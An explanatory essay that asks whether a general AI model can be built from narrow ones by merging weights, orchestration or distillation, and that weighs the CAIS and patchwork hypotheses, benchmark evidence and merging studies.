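# Whether a general AI model can be assembled from separately acquired narrow models

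## What would it mean to assemble a general model from narrow ones?

A composite AI system is a group of separately trained models joined so that a user can treat them as one. The models may be narrow, meaning that each is competent in one domain or kind of task and weak or useless outside it. A general model is a single model that is competent across many unrelated tasks, including tasks nobody specifically trained it for. The large language models behind chatbots are familiar examples. Companies sell both kinds, and a buyer can buy from several companies at once. Whether that buyer could combine models that each look unremarkable into something close to a general model is partly a question about engineering and partly one about rules, because most of the rules apply to one model at a time.

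### Models, weights and access

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question or an image, into an output. Most current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of small processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Developers train the network by giving it examples and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes. The trained network's behavior depends on these weights, so anyone who has the file containing them has, for practical purposes, the model.

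Developers train a general model in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes pre-training as exposure to billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which has broad information but no particular use yet. Fine-tuning, a much cheaper round of training, then adapts the base model to a purpose, for instance by showing it a large collection of radiological images. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which is the main reason anyone would want to assemble one from narrow models.

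A buyer can either use a model through hosted access or obtain its weights and run them on their own or rented machines. Under hosted access, the model stays on the computers of the seller or a cloud provider, and the buyer sends requests and receives answers, usually through an API (a programming interface that lets one program call another). Bengio and colleagues reserve "hosted access" for models that people can reach only through an app, but the wider sense is more useful for this question because the seller keeps the weights whether the buyer uses an app or an API.

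Open-weight models are those whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. "Open source" is a stricter label. Most developers of open-weight models withhold the training data and code, and some add restrictive licence terms, as Meta does with Llama.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer decide who gets access, monitor what they do or roll back a faulty release, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. The developer also can't reverse the decision, because deleting the weights from a website doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, gives the example of Mistral AI, which released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol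 that no single party controls.

However, someone who has the file may not be able to use it. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so they expect misuse of frontier models to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

### Three things sold as "narrow"

Sellers use "specialised" for very different products. Some models are narrow by construction, meaning that they were trained for one job and can do nothing else. Chess programs, classifiers of animal species and protein-structure predictors are examples. A protein-structure predictor takes in a description of a molecule and outputs a shape, and it cannot draft a contract whatever input it is given.

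Not everyone draws the line between narrow and general models in the same place. Bengio and colleagues class AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biomolecules, as general-purpose because models of this type can also be used to predict protein interactions or design peptides. All of these tasks belong to molecular biology, so AlphaFold 3 is narrow by the definition above.

Narrow models can be dangerous and poorly safeguarded. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the work by Bengio and colleagues, only 3% of 375 surveyed biological AI tools have any safeguards. Of the best-performing tools, 23% have high misuse potential, and 61.5% of those are fully open source. Anyone collecting narrow models in this field can therefore often get them without going through a seller who could question their purpose.

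Other products are general models tuned for one field, such as legal drafting or medical note-taking. Their breadth comes from the base model, and tuning may reduce it but doesn't remove it all. The software around a model can specialise it too. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) note in *Distributional AGI Safety* that such software usually builds in knowledge of one domain and may make the system less general elsewhere.

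Tuned models from different sellers may also share a base model. Tse and colleagues worry about flaws that spread when a few open base models underlie a large share of applications. In that case, a buyer who gets five specialist models from different sellers may have five tuned versions of the same model.

Some products that seem narrow are general models behind a restricted interface. Bengio and colleagues mention a customer-service chatbot that one company designs but that runs on another company's general model. Such a chatbot can be narrow merely because of the instructions and filters around it. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that these two Anthropic products are the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards, including limits on certain cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5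 had some of those safeguards lifted and a more limited release. Fable 5 is not a narrow model, but the pair shows how one set of weights can become two products with different apparent abilities.

The answer to the whole question turns on which of these the buyer has:

- With a restricted general model there is nothing to assemble. The buyer is already using a general model, and all that matters is whether the restriction holds.
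- With tuned models the combination has to preserve a breadth that already exists while collecting the extra skills. Success would be useful to know about, but it would not show that general ability can come out of narrow parts.
- With models that are narrow by construction, the combination itself has to supply the generality. This is the strong claim, and only experiments with parts of this kind can support it.

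### Three routes, and what each needs from the seller

One method is model merging, which combines the numbers in several weight files into a single new file, for example by averaging them. NTIA lists merging among the ways to customise a model without new data, and customisation generally takes far less computing power than training from scratch. The buyer must have the weights of every model being merged, so hosted access is not enough, but needs nothing more from the sellers after receiving the files.

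Another way is to leave the models as they are and add an orchestrator, a program or model that splits up a task, assigns the parts and combines the answers. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. One agent (a model with tools that let it act on its own) searches for market news and company filings, another extracts revenue and income figures from the filings, a third runs code to analyse trends, and the orchestrator writes the summary. The buyer needs only hosted access to the models, but needs it for as long as the system runs, so each seller handles the requests sent to its model and can cut the buyer off.

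Distillation, the remaining route, means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), and a buyer could use several teachers. The buyer needs the teachers' answers, a student model and the computing power to train it, but not the teachers' weights. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from state-of-the-art ones. They add that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, because it needs an existing teacher, but it can spread advanced abilities even when the teacher is closed. A seller cannot stop the training by closing the buyer's account once the buyer has collected the answers.

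### Who sells

Developers sell hosted access to their own models, and some publish weights. Cloud providers host other firms' models and rent out hardware on which customers can run models they have downloaded. Model hubs such as Hugging Face distribute weight files, mostly without charge. Aggregators offer many developers' models through one account, with a single bill. Some resellers provide access without the developer's permission.

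People can also reach a model through ordinary business software, a channel that is easy to overlook. The National Law Review advised companies tracing their use of Anthropic's models to check internal tools, sales platforms, customer workflows and code-management systems, since any of these might be calling the API. A person can therefore use a model daily without dealing with its developer. The developer's knowledge of who is using the model then depends heavily on what the intermediary records and passes on.

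### One model, one sale, one customer

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses the term "model-level governance" for measures that start from what a single model can do. Typically, a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities before release and adds safeguards accordingly. This works as long as the computing power and data used in training largely determine what the model can do. Goemans and colleagues argue that improvement increasingly comes from tools, software that coordinates several models, tuning for a narrow use, and extra computation when the model is used. One of their examples is Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger and became the first agent of its type to find a previously unknown software vulnerability.

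Tomašev and colleagues observe that most current safety methods also assume one powerful system, whereas under their "patchwork" hypothesis general ability might first appear in a network of less capable agents. Commercial and legal controls likewise apply to one thing at a time. A licence covers one model, and a customer check covers one account. Even the US export directive of June 2026 was a letter to a single company about its own models (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*). The government lifted the directive at the end of that month (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). A seller can comply with all of these rules without learning what else the buyer has.

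The rules may still work. If the base model limits what a composite can do, then controlling the best individual models also controls the best composites. Goemans and colleagues consider this objection and grant that many of the impressive demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. They reply that as the abilities available to everyone improve, more people can reach a dangerous level, even if the highest level stays the same. That is a fair point about access, but only measurement can show whether combining models adds much to what the strongest one could do alone.

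### Two tests

A composite passes the parity test if it matches a general model that a developer trained as a single model. The comparison must cover many unrelated tasks, including some that none of the specialists was built for. If a composite of a mathematics model and a coding model scores well on mathematics and coding, that shows that combining the models preserved their abilities, but it isn't evidence of generality.

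A composite passes the advantage test if it beats the best single model that its buyer could already get. This is a high standard, because advanced open-weight models trail the leading proprietary ones by only several months according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), and by less than a year according to an estimate by Bengio and colleagues. Anyone with enough hardware can therefore download a general model not far short of the frontier, and a composite that performs worse than that model gives its owner no added capability. The standard also depends on the buyer. A firm with an account at a leading developer should compare the composite with that developer's best model, while a buyer whom those developers refuse to serve should compare it with open-weight models.

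This is close to the "marginal risk" reasoning that NTIA applied to open-weight models, which counts only the risk a release adds to what already exists. NTIA also warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another, and the same applies here. Bengio and colleagues add that small increases in risk can accumulate into a large one.

Differences in computing power can make either comparison misleading. Goemans and colleagues cite a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, that performed on a par with OpenAI's larger o3-mini by using a method that applies more computation to each question. They also report that DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed the generally superior Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). Neither result involved combining different models. A composite that puts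 every question to five similar models uses roughly five times as much computation as one of them alone, so a single rival should be given the same amount before anyone attributes an improvement to the combination.

Tomašev and colleagues propose recognising a patchwork system by whether the group routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, across enough domains to count as general. The breadth requirement is right, but the test compares the group only with its own members. Three mediocre specialist models can easily do better together than any of them does alone, and still do worse than a model that anyone can download for free.

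A composite can also pass one test and fail the other. One that equals a general model from two years ago passes the parity test but gives its owner no advantage. A composite that finds software vulnerabilities better than any available model, but is hopeless at everything else, gives its owner an advantage in that field without being general. A government worried about cyberattacks would have more reason to fear this second composite than the first.

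## Can general ability arise from a collection of specialists?

The best-known argument that general ability can arise from a collection of specialists comes from *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), which proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Drexler argued against the usual picture of advanced AI as a single agent with a mind and goals of its own.

In Drexler's model, AI consists of services that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a text or recognising a face. No single service has to be general. The collection becomes general because it keeps growing, and because one of its services develops new ones. If no existing service can do a task, the system can make one that does. Drexler concludes that a broad enough set of services, well integrated and able to grow in this way, is general artificial intelligence.

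He pictures the services as tiles on a floor. Every possible task is a point on the floor, with similar tasks close together, and each service covers the tasks it can do. A broader service is a bigger tile, and a gap is a service nobody has developed yet. The total area covered is what matters, so many small tiles can do as well as a few big ones.

The system must then match each task to a suitable service. Drexler suggests turning both tasks and services into embeddings, which are lists of numbers arranged so that similar things get similar numbers, and looking for the services closest to the task. This search takes little computing power. He cites a 2017 algorithm that could find 100 near neighbours among more than ten million embeddings within milliseconds on one processor. If no existing service fits the task, a slower process trains a new one, which takes data and computing power the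 first time. If that fails, automated AI research can look for new training methods and network designs.

Someone who buys twenty specialist models can perform the tasks those models handle, individually or chained together. In Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) model, covering other tasks depends on a service that develops new services, which none of the twenty sellers has supplied. CAIS is therefore a better argument about a whole economy of AI development than about a fixed set of finished models.

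Some of its premises are also dated. In 2019 Drexler called AI systems "notoriously narrow" and thought it would be surprising if one network design turned out to be best at choosing Go moves, identifying faces and translating English into French. One design may still not be best at all three, but general models now do a decent job of many tasks that used to need separate systems, so a collection of specialists is no longer the only way to get breadth.

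Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes compound systems as dominant and orchestration as central. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, credits Drexler in his newsletter Import AI (2026) with seeing before ChatGPT that powerful AI would first arrive as a set of interacting services. These seem to be fair descriptions of how companies deploy AI. However, the components are often general language models with narrow instructions, so the success of such systems doesn't support the strong claim.

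### The patchwork hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite CAIS as a precedent for their patchwork hypothesis that general ability may first appear in a group of agents. Their standard for general ability is being able to do any task humans routinely perform. One of their comparisons is to a research institution, which can solve problems too broad for any one scholar.

In Tomašev and colleagues' example of the financial report, Agent A orchestrates the work, B searches, C extracts the figures and D runs the code. They say that the group can do financial analysis, although no member can.

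That is true in the sense that B can't run code and D can't search, but A has the hardest task. It has to work out that a financial report needs filings, then figures, then trends, assign each step to an agent, and combine the results into a coherent document. If C misreads a revenue figure, D will calculate a trend from the wrong number, and only A is in a position to detect the error. An agent that could do this for legal briefs and chemistry problems as well as financial reports would already be most of the way to being a general model, and B, C and D would look more like its tools.

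The hypothesis requires that the agents have complementary skills and a common way to communicate. Tomašev and colleagues point to two existing standards, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent protocol, and suggest that the spread of such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents.

Connecting agents also has to become cheap, or the network will stay sparse and general ability will arrive later, if at all. The same paper predicts that demand for specialists will last, because a frontier model costs too much for most tasks and businesses pick cheaper models that are good enough. This explains why a company would use a specialist to process invoices, but it's a weaker reason to expect a group of specialists to outperform the frontier model, since the company chose them for their price.

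Finally, tasks have to reach the right agents. A central orchestrator can assign them, or agents can find and pay one another in a market. When no agent has the necessary skill, the group can break the task down further, reframe it, or have several agents work on it together. People could also fill gaps. Tomašev and colleagues concede that this arguably makes the hypothesis trivial. They say a mixed group still counts, in a weaker sense, if the people do only narrow jobs and the AI agents set the objectives.

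They add that the change could be sudden if someone introduced an orchestrator that was better at dividing up tasks and finding the right tools. That is one reason they want safeguards for whole networks of agents. It also counts against the idea that the specialists supply the generality, because an orchestrator that turned the same specialists into a general system must have supplied what was missing.

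### The joining work

Richard Ngo's *Comments on CAIS* (2019), an early reply to Drexler, raised this problem. Ngo, an AI researcher, agreed with Drexler that AI services might well replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs before anyone built a single system that outdid humans at nearly everything. For example, a model might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding law the way they do. But he had doubts about how the services would work together.

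Ngo argued that many tasks can't be divided into separate parts. While writing his reply to Drexler, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, revise it as he went, and draw on a wide range of background knowledge. It's hard to see how one service could understand the ideas and then pass that understanding to another that writes the essay. Ngo also pointed out that people use most of the same mental faculties from task to task. If many services need the same faculties, it is more efficient to build those faculties once, in one system. Combining modules to do something new would also require a broad understanding of the world.

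A general system could still have parts. Ngo claimed that parts whose roles and connections are set by humans will lose to parts that learned their roles in training. Specialists from different sellers are an extreme case of the first kind, because their developers trained them separately and they can exchange only text, files or some other fixed format.

Drexler could reply that joining the models just takes more services, one to split up tasks and another to match them to models. Ngo expected this reply and said the real disagreement would then be over how well an overseer made of separate services competes with a unified one.

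The embedding lookup solves only part of the problem. It can find a tax model for a question about tax, but if a company asks whether it should open a factory in Poland, that question isn't close to any one specialist. Something has to work out that it involves tax, labour law, energy prices and shipping before the lookup can find the right models, and then has to weigh four answers that may conflict.

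Checking answers raises a similar difficulty. A program can run code against a set of tests without understanding what the code is for. There is no such set of tests for a legal opinion, and whoever judges it needs much of the knowledge that went into writing it. Tomašev and colleagues face this problem when they discuss automatic payment for completed work. Ordinary software can't assess a complex result, so they turn to AI judges, which would also need protection against manipulation.

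Supporters of the approach may accept that joining narrow models is hard. The MLSysBook chapter *AGI Systems* treats general intelligence as primarily a problem of systems integration. Supporters and critics disagree about whether narrow parts can do the integrating.

If narrow models can't act as the orchestrator, then a buyer with a working composite has given a general model some specialist tools rather than assembled a general model from narrow ones. That defeats the strong claim, but it may not matter much in practice, because the buyer can use a general open-weight model as the orchestrator. The orchestrator may not need to be very good, just as a hospital receptionist can send patients to the right department without being able to operate on them. Such a system might still pass the advantage test, depending on how often the joining goes wrong and how serious each mistake is.

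### Ten steps in a row

Suppose a task takes ten steps and fails if any step fails. Specialists succeed on 90% of the steps in their own field. A router, the part of an orchestrator that chooses which model to use, picks the right specialist 95% of the time. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, and all ten succeed with probability 0.855¹⁰, or about 21%. A generalist that succeeds on 88% of steps needs no router and finishes the task about 28% of the time. The system of specialists is therefore worse at the task, even though each specialist outperforms the generalist in its own field.

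If a checker catches half of the failed steps and the system retries each of those once, the chance of getting a step right rises to 0.855 + (0.145 × 0.5 × 0.855), or about 0.917. The specialists then finish the task about 42% of the time, twice as often as before. With an equally good checker, the generalist would finish it about 50% of the time.

| System | One step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists, router right 95% of the time | 85.5% | 21% |
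| Generalist | 88% | 28% |
| Specialists, router always right | 90% | 35% |
| Specialists with checker and one retry | 91.7% | 42% |
| Generalist with the same checker | 93.3% | 50% |
| Perfect specialists, router right 95% of the time | 95% | 60% |

The specialists' own mistakes cause most of the failures here, but routing errors are what put them behind the generalist. The specialists lead by only two percentage points in their own fields, and routing errors lower their success rate by four and a half. Without a checker, the router would have to be right about 97.8% of the time for the specialists to match the generalist. Routing errors matter less against a weaker rival. A generalist that succeeded at 80% of steps would finish only 11% of the time, and the specialists would win even with the original router. A checker that caught every failure would raise the specialists' completion rate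 to 81%. So a composite has the best prospects where specialists are far ahead of general models, or where a reliable check is easy to run.

These numbers depend on three generous assumptions. The first is that a retry has the same odds of success as the first attempt, whereas a real router might repeat its mistake. If it always did, the 42% would fall to about 34%. The second is that the checker raises no false alarms. If it sent 10% of the correct steps back to be redone, the figure would be about 37%. The third is that every step falls within some specialist's field. If one step in twenty fell outside all of them and failed, the system without a checker would finish about one task in eight.

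Other assumptions are pessimistic. One is that a step sent to the wrong specialist always fails, although a general model tuned for one field would often handle work outside it. Another is that steps fail independently of one another. If failures were concentrated in a few hard tasks instead, both systems would finish more tasks than the table shows.

### Do skills come together or separately?

The example assumes that one model can be nearly as good as a specialist in every field. This could be possible because of transfer, where a model that learns several skills together may get better at each of them and at tasks it was never trained on. Specialists trained separately would not get this benefit.

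Benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, provide some indirect evidence. Epoch AI, a research organisation, measured how similarly different benchmarks rank models, on a scale where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. The median for pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

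A model that does well on one kind of test usually does well on the others, as if a single quantity affected all the scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 language models on ten benchmarks and attributes 75% of the variation in scores to one common factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies a related technique to a larger set of benchmarks and attributes about half of the variation to one factor.

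Epoch AI also publishes a capabilities index that combines 41 benchmarks into one number per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which places each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. Epoch AI found that a model's index number predicts its actual scores well, which is evidence of a common factor. The existence of the index alone proves nothing about such a factor, because the method assumes a single scale.

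It is hard to say how much of this is transfer. Newer models trained with more computing power tend to be better at everything, so any comparison that spans many years will show strong agreement. Epoch AI gives the example of a benchmark with results from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, two models that nearly any test would rank in the same order.

The choice of benchmarks matters too. The 2026 study with 156 models interprets the strong agreement partly as a sign that current benchmarks keep measuring the same thing. Not all researchers find a single factor. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) supports one, with some remaining correlations between tests that share content such as science and mathematics, but cites earlier work that found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The *ADELE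 technical blog*, on evaluating AI, attributes this conflict to tests that cover too narrow a range of abilities.

A bigger problem for a buyer of narrow models is that this evidence comes from language models whose developers were mostly trying to make them good at everything. It doesn't include chess programs or protein-structure predictors, which would score close to zero on most of these tests however good they were in their own field. We can conclude from the common factor that general models differ mainly in their overall level of ability, but not what happens when someone combines narrow ones.

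Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models get better at all of them only because customers want them all and developers pay for each.

A little evidence supports the contingent world. After removing the common factor, Epoch AI found a second, much weaker pattern, which it named "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. These models were relatively good at tasks that involve acting on a computer and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. This fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents and suggests that progress there did not carry over fully to mathematics. But the pattern was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI doesn't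 treat it as strong evidence. It sees the large sums developers spend on specialised training data as better evidence, although that data might also improve performance on other tasks.

In the deep world, narrow models would lack the ability that lets a general model deal with unfamiliar tasks, and buying more of them wouldn't help. In the contingent world, a general model is something like a collection of specialists that one developer paid for and trained into a single set of weights. A buyer could hope to match it by acquiring the same skills separately, if combining the models didn't cancel out the gains.

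Epoch AI suggests that one way to find out which world is closer to ours would be to give models a truly unusual test and see whether the results follow the common factor. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell what would be unusual. Anyone who wants to show that a composite can handle tasks none of its specialists trained for will have the same problem with every seller that supplied a specialist.

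## Can the weights of separate specialists be combined into one model?

Model merging combines the weights of separately trained models into a single model, which directly tests whether combining them cancels out what each one learned. It needs no further training, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than one of the originals, according to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026). Merging is also common. Many of the top entries on a public Hugging Face leaderboard came from merges, according to Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*.

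### Averaging, task arithmetic and TIES

Fine-tuning turns a base model into a specialist by changing its weights. The task vector is the specialist's weights minus the base model's, so it lists how much fine-tuning changed each weight.

Plain averaging adds up the specialists' weights and divides by the number of specialists. This is the same as averaging their task vectors and adding the result to the base model. Task arithmetic adds the task vectors together, multiplies the sum by a scaling factor λ, and adds that to the base:

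merged weights = base weights + λ × (task vector 1 + task vector 2 + …)

People usually choose λ by testing several values on held-out examples. With two specialists and λ = 0.5, task arithmetic is identical to plain averaging.

Suppose a model has only three weights. Fine-tuning on law changes them by (0.4, −0.2, 0), and fine-tuning on medicine changes them by (−0.3, 0, 0.5). The average is (0.05, −0.1, 0.25). The two changes to the first weight conflict, which researchers call interference, and they almost cancel, so the merged model has neither. Averaging also halves the changes to the second and third weights, even though only one specialist changed each. Task arithmetic with λ = 1 adds the changes instead, giving (0.1, −0.2, 0.5). This restores the changes to the second and third weights in full, but the changes to the first still almost cancel.

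TIES, a method from 2023, is meant to reduce interference in three steps. It first trims each task vector by setting the smallest entries to zero. For each weight, it then chooses the sign, positive or negative, with the larger total across the specialists. Finally, it averages only the nonzero entries with that sign. In the example, without trimming, the positive change of 0.4 outweighs the negative change of 0.3, so TIES keeps 0.4 and discards the other. The result is (0.4, −0.2, 0.5). Trimming each task vector to its largest entry would also have removed the −0.2.

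This works very well for the legal specialist but not for the medical one, because the first weight has now moved in the opposite direction from its change in medical training. TIES keeps one side of each conflict, which works if the discarded change didn't matter much. A related method, DARE, discards a random share of each task vector and scales up the rest to compensate.

### Why the models need a common base

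All of this arithmetic assumes that each weight in one model does the same job as the weight in the same position in the other. That is roughly true of two models tuned from the same base, but there is no reason to expect it of two models trained separately from scratch.

Averaging the weights of two networks can produce a network worse than either original, even when the originals give identical answers. For example, two tiny image networks might each have two processing units, one that responds to edges and one that responds to color, but in opposite orders. Averaging them produces two units that each respond to a mix of edges and color. Some methods first reorder the units of one network to match the other, but these work only if the two networks have corresponding units.

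The usual explanation for why merging works is based on the loss, a number that measures how wrong a model's predictions are. According to the 2026 survey, models tuned from the same pre-trained starting point tend to lie in the same "loss basin", a region of possible weights where the loss is low. The loss also stays low along the straight line between two such models, which includes their average. Horoi and colleagues attribute this to the large part of their training that the models share.

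Mahdavinia, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging*, think the basin is only part of the explanation. They fine-tuned specialists from Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight Meta model with eight billion weights, and estimated how steeply the loss rises when each weight changes. The pattern was very similar across specialists. They argue that this similarity is why plain averaging often does nearly as well as more elaborate methods. In their view, the main remaining problem is the small, unimportant changes that fine-tuning makes.

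The files also have to be the same shape. *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) finds that merging methods overwhelmingly assume the models share starting weights, network design and file layout, and often a tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) merged other people's models, but only those built from the same base model. For each of four bases, it took 12 publicly available checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) and merged between two and 12 at a time.

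Some methods get around the rule, but they take extra work and do something slightly different. *Transport and Merge* (2026) compares how two differently built models respond to a small set of inputs, estimates which parts correspond, and uses this to transfer knowledge into one of them. The method consistently improved the receiving model on low-resource languages and specialist fields. This is useful for someone who wants a better small model, but it transfers knowledge from a stronger model to a weaker one rather than combining the two as equals. *NinaXander* (2026) describes an older method, FuseLLM, which combines the outputs of different models but has to match up their tokens and train the target model further. *NinaXander*'s own method merges no weights and instead leaves blocks of two models unchanged and converts the signals that pass between them.

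For a buyer, the origin of the models matters more than what the seller calls them. A chess program and a protein-structure predictor have no common base model, so their weights can't be averaged. A legal model and a medical model from rival companies may merge easily if both companies started from the same open-weight model and both provide their weights. This could happen fairly often, since many products are built on a few open base models. Plain averaging doesn't require the base model's weights, although task arithmetic and TIES do.

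Merging can't test the strong claim that a general model can be built from narrow parts, because the models that merge well are fine-tuned versions of a general model. Nobody can use this method to merge models that were built to be narrow.

### What each extra specialist adds

*Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how merging scales. The researchers tuned nine specialists from each of several Qwen2.5 base models, with sizes from 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. Five specialists covered branches of mathematics, three covered physics, chemistry and biology, and one covered code. The researchers then merged different subsets of the nine by plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE, producing 10,866 merged models, and measured the loss on text not used in training.

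A single formula fitted the results closely:

average loss = L₀ + B·N⁻ᵝ + A·N⁻ᵞ / (k + b)

Here N is the size of the base model and k is the number of specialists in the merge. The other letters are constants estimated from the data. The first two terms form a floor that depends on N and that adding specialists cannot lower. The last term shrinks as k grows.

The last term shrinks quickly at first. If b is zero, it falls to a fifth of its one-specialist value with five specialists and a ninth with nine, so going from one specialist to five gives 90% of the improvement of going from one to nine. In the measurements, the curve bends at about five or six specialists. Larger models had a lower floor and needed fewer specialists to get near it. The choice of merging method also made less difference to them.

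Wang and colleagues derive the shape of the curve from the statistics of averaging. They treat the task vectors as random draws with an average μ and a spread Σ. An average of k draws has the same μ, but its spread is only Σ/k. If g is the slope of the loss at the base model and H is its curvature, then for a plain average the expected loss is approximately

loss of the base + g·μ + ½ μᵀHμ + Tr(HΣ) / 2k

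where Tr(HΣ) is a single number that is large when the specialists differ in directions that affect the loss. Only the last term contains k.

As the number of merged specialists, k, grows, the merged model approaches the base model shifted by the average task vector. Adding specialists makes the result depend less on which ones are included, but it also reduces the weight of each one. In a plain average of nine, each specialist's changes count for only a ninth, so the merged model doesn't have all nine skills at full strength.

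The experiment favored merging in some respects. The same team trained all nine specialists with identical settings, on worked answers from a single model, DeepSeek-R1. The team also tried public checkpoints with less uniform histories, which are closer to what a buyer would have. They measured cross-entropy, which is based on how much probability a model gives to each correct next token, and a model can improve on this measure without solving more problems.

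### Separate training against joint training

The obvious alternative to merging specialists is to train one model on all the data. Wang and colleagues report that merging performs nearly as well, at least on their measure. Experiments that score finished answers have produced conflicting results about which is better.

Arnob, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Sparse Adapters for Scalable Merging of Parameter Efficient Experts*, merged 20 specialists and found that they performed much worse once merged. They trained each specialist from Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion weights, on up to 10,000 examples of one language task. They scored answers by how much the wording overlapped with a reference answer, with a maximum score of 100. They tested the merged models on the 20 tasks and on ten others that no specialist had trained for.

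| Model | 20 trained tasks | 10 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fully tuned specialists, plain averaging | 45.33 | 38.98 |
| Fully tuned specialists, task arithmetic | 39.40 | 25.31 |
| Fully tuned specialists, TIES | 50.21 | 46.16 |
| Specialists that changed few weights, averaging | 51.44 | 43.09 |
| One model trained on all 20 tasks | 77.15 | 54.00 |

Results on the new tasks are the better evidence about generality. The jointly trained model beat the best merge by nearly eight points on them, which suggests that learning many tasks together helped it with unfamiliar ones. Earlier studies with fewer specialists had found the reverse. Arnob and colleagues suggest that training on 20 varied tasks let the joint model learn patterns that individual specialists missed. That fits the idea of transfer between skills, but because the scores are based on wording, the joint model may also have gained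 points by learning the expected style of answer.

Training each specialist in the fourth row changed only 2.37% of the weights. The specialists' changes overlapped less, so plain averaging harmed them less. A buyer can't arrange this, since each seller has already decided how to train its model.

*Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result. The researchers converted ordinary language models to a design that runs faster on long texts. Each converted model started with the original's weights and learned to imitate the original's outputs. In one version, the researchers trained four specialists, for mathematics, science, code and conversation, on about five billion tokens each and merged them by weighted averaging. In the other, they trained one generalist on 20 billion tokens of mixed data. They made both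 versions from Llama 3.1 8B and from Qwen2.5 7B.

| Test (share correct) | Llama original | Llama merged | Llama generalist | Qwen original | Qwen merged | Qwen generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, mathematics | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| HumanEval, coding | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| MBPP+, coding | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
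| GPQA, science | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

The Llama merge beat the generalist on mathematics by 0.54 to 0.37, a large gap for the same number of tokens. With Qwen, the gap was only 0.65 to 0.63. The training data may partly explain this difference. The paper lists a single data mixture for the generalist. Within each field, its proportions match those of the Qwen specialists' data, but the Llama specialists trained on different mixtures. If the Llama generalist used the listed mixture, the Llama comparison changed the data as well as the method, while the Qwen comparison held the data constant and showed a modest advantage for merging.

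Merging also let the researchers choose how much each specialist should count by trying out combinations on small sets of tests. For Llama, they settled on 35% mathematics, 35% code, 20% science and 10% conversation. The merged models still did worse at science than the science specialist alone, which the researchers attribute to interference.

The original models also matter for interpreting this result. Llama scored 0.51 on MATH500 before it was converted, so the specialists were mostly recovering old abilities under a new design, and the generalist recovered fewer of them. Arnob and colleagues' specialists had to learn 20 tasks, and they learned far more than merging could preserve. Four models that stay close to a capable original are probably easier to merge than 20 that have each moved away from it in a different direction.

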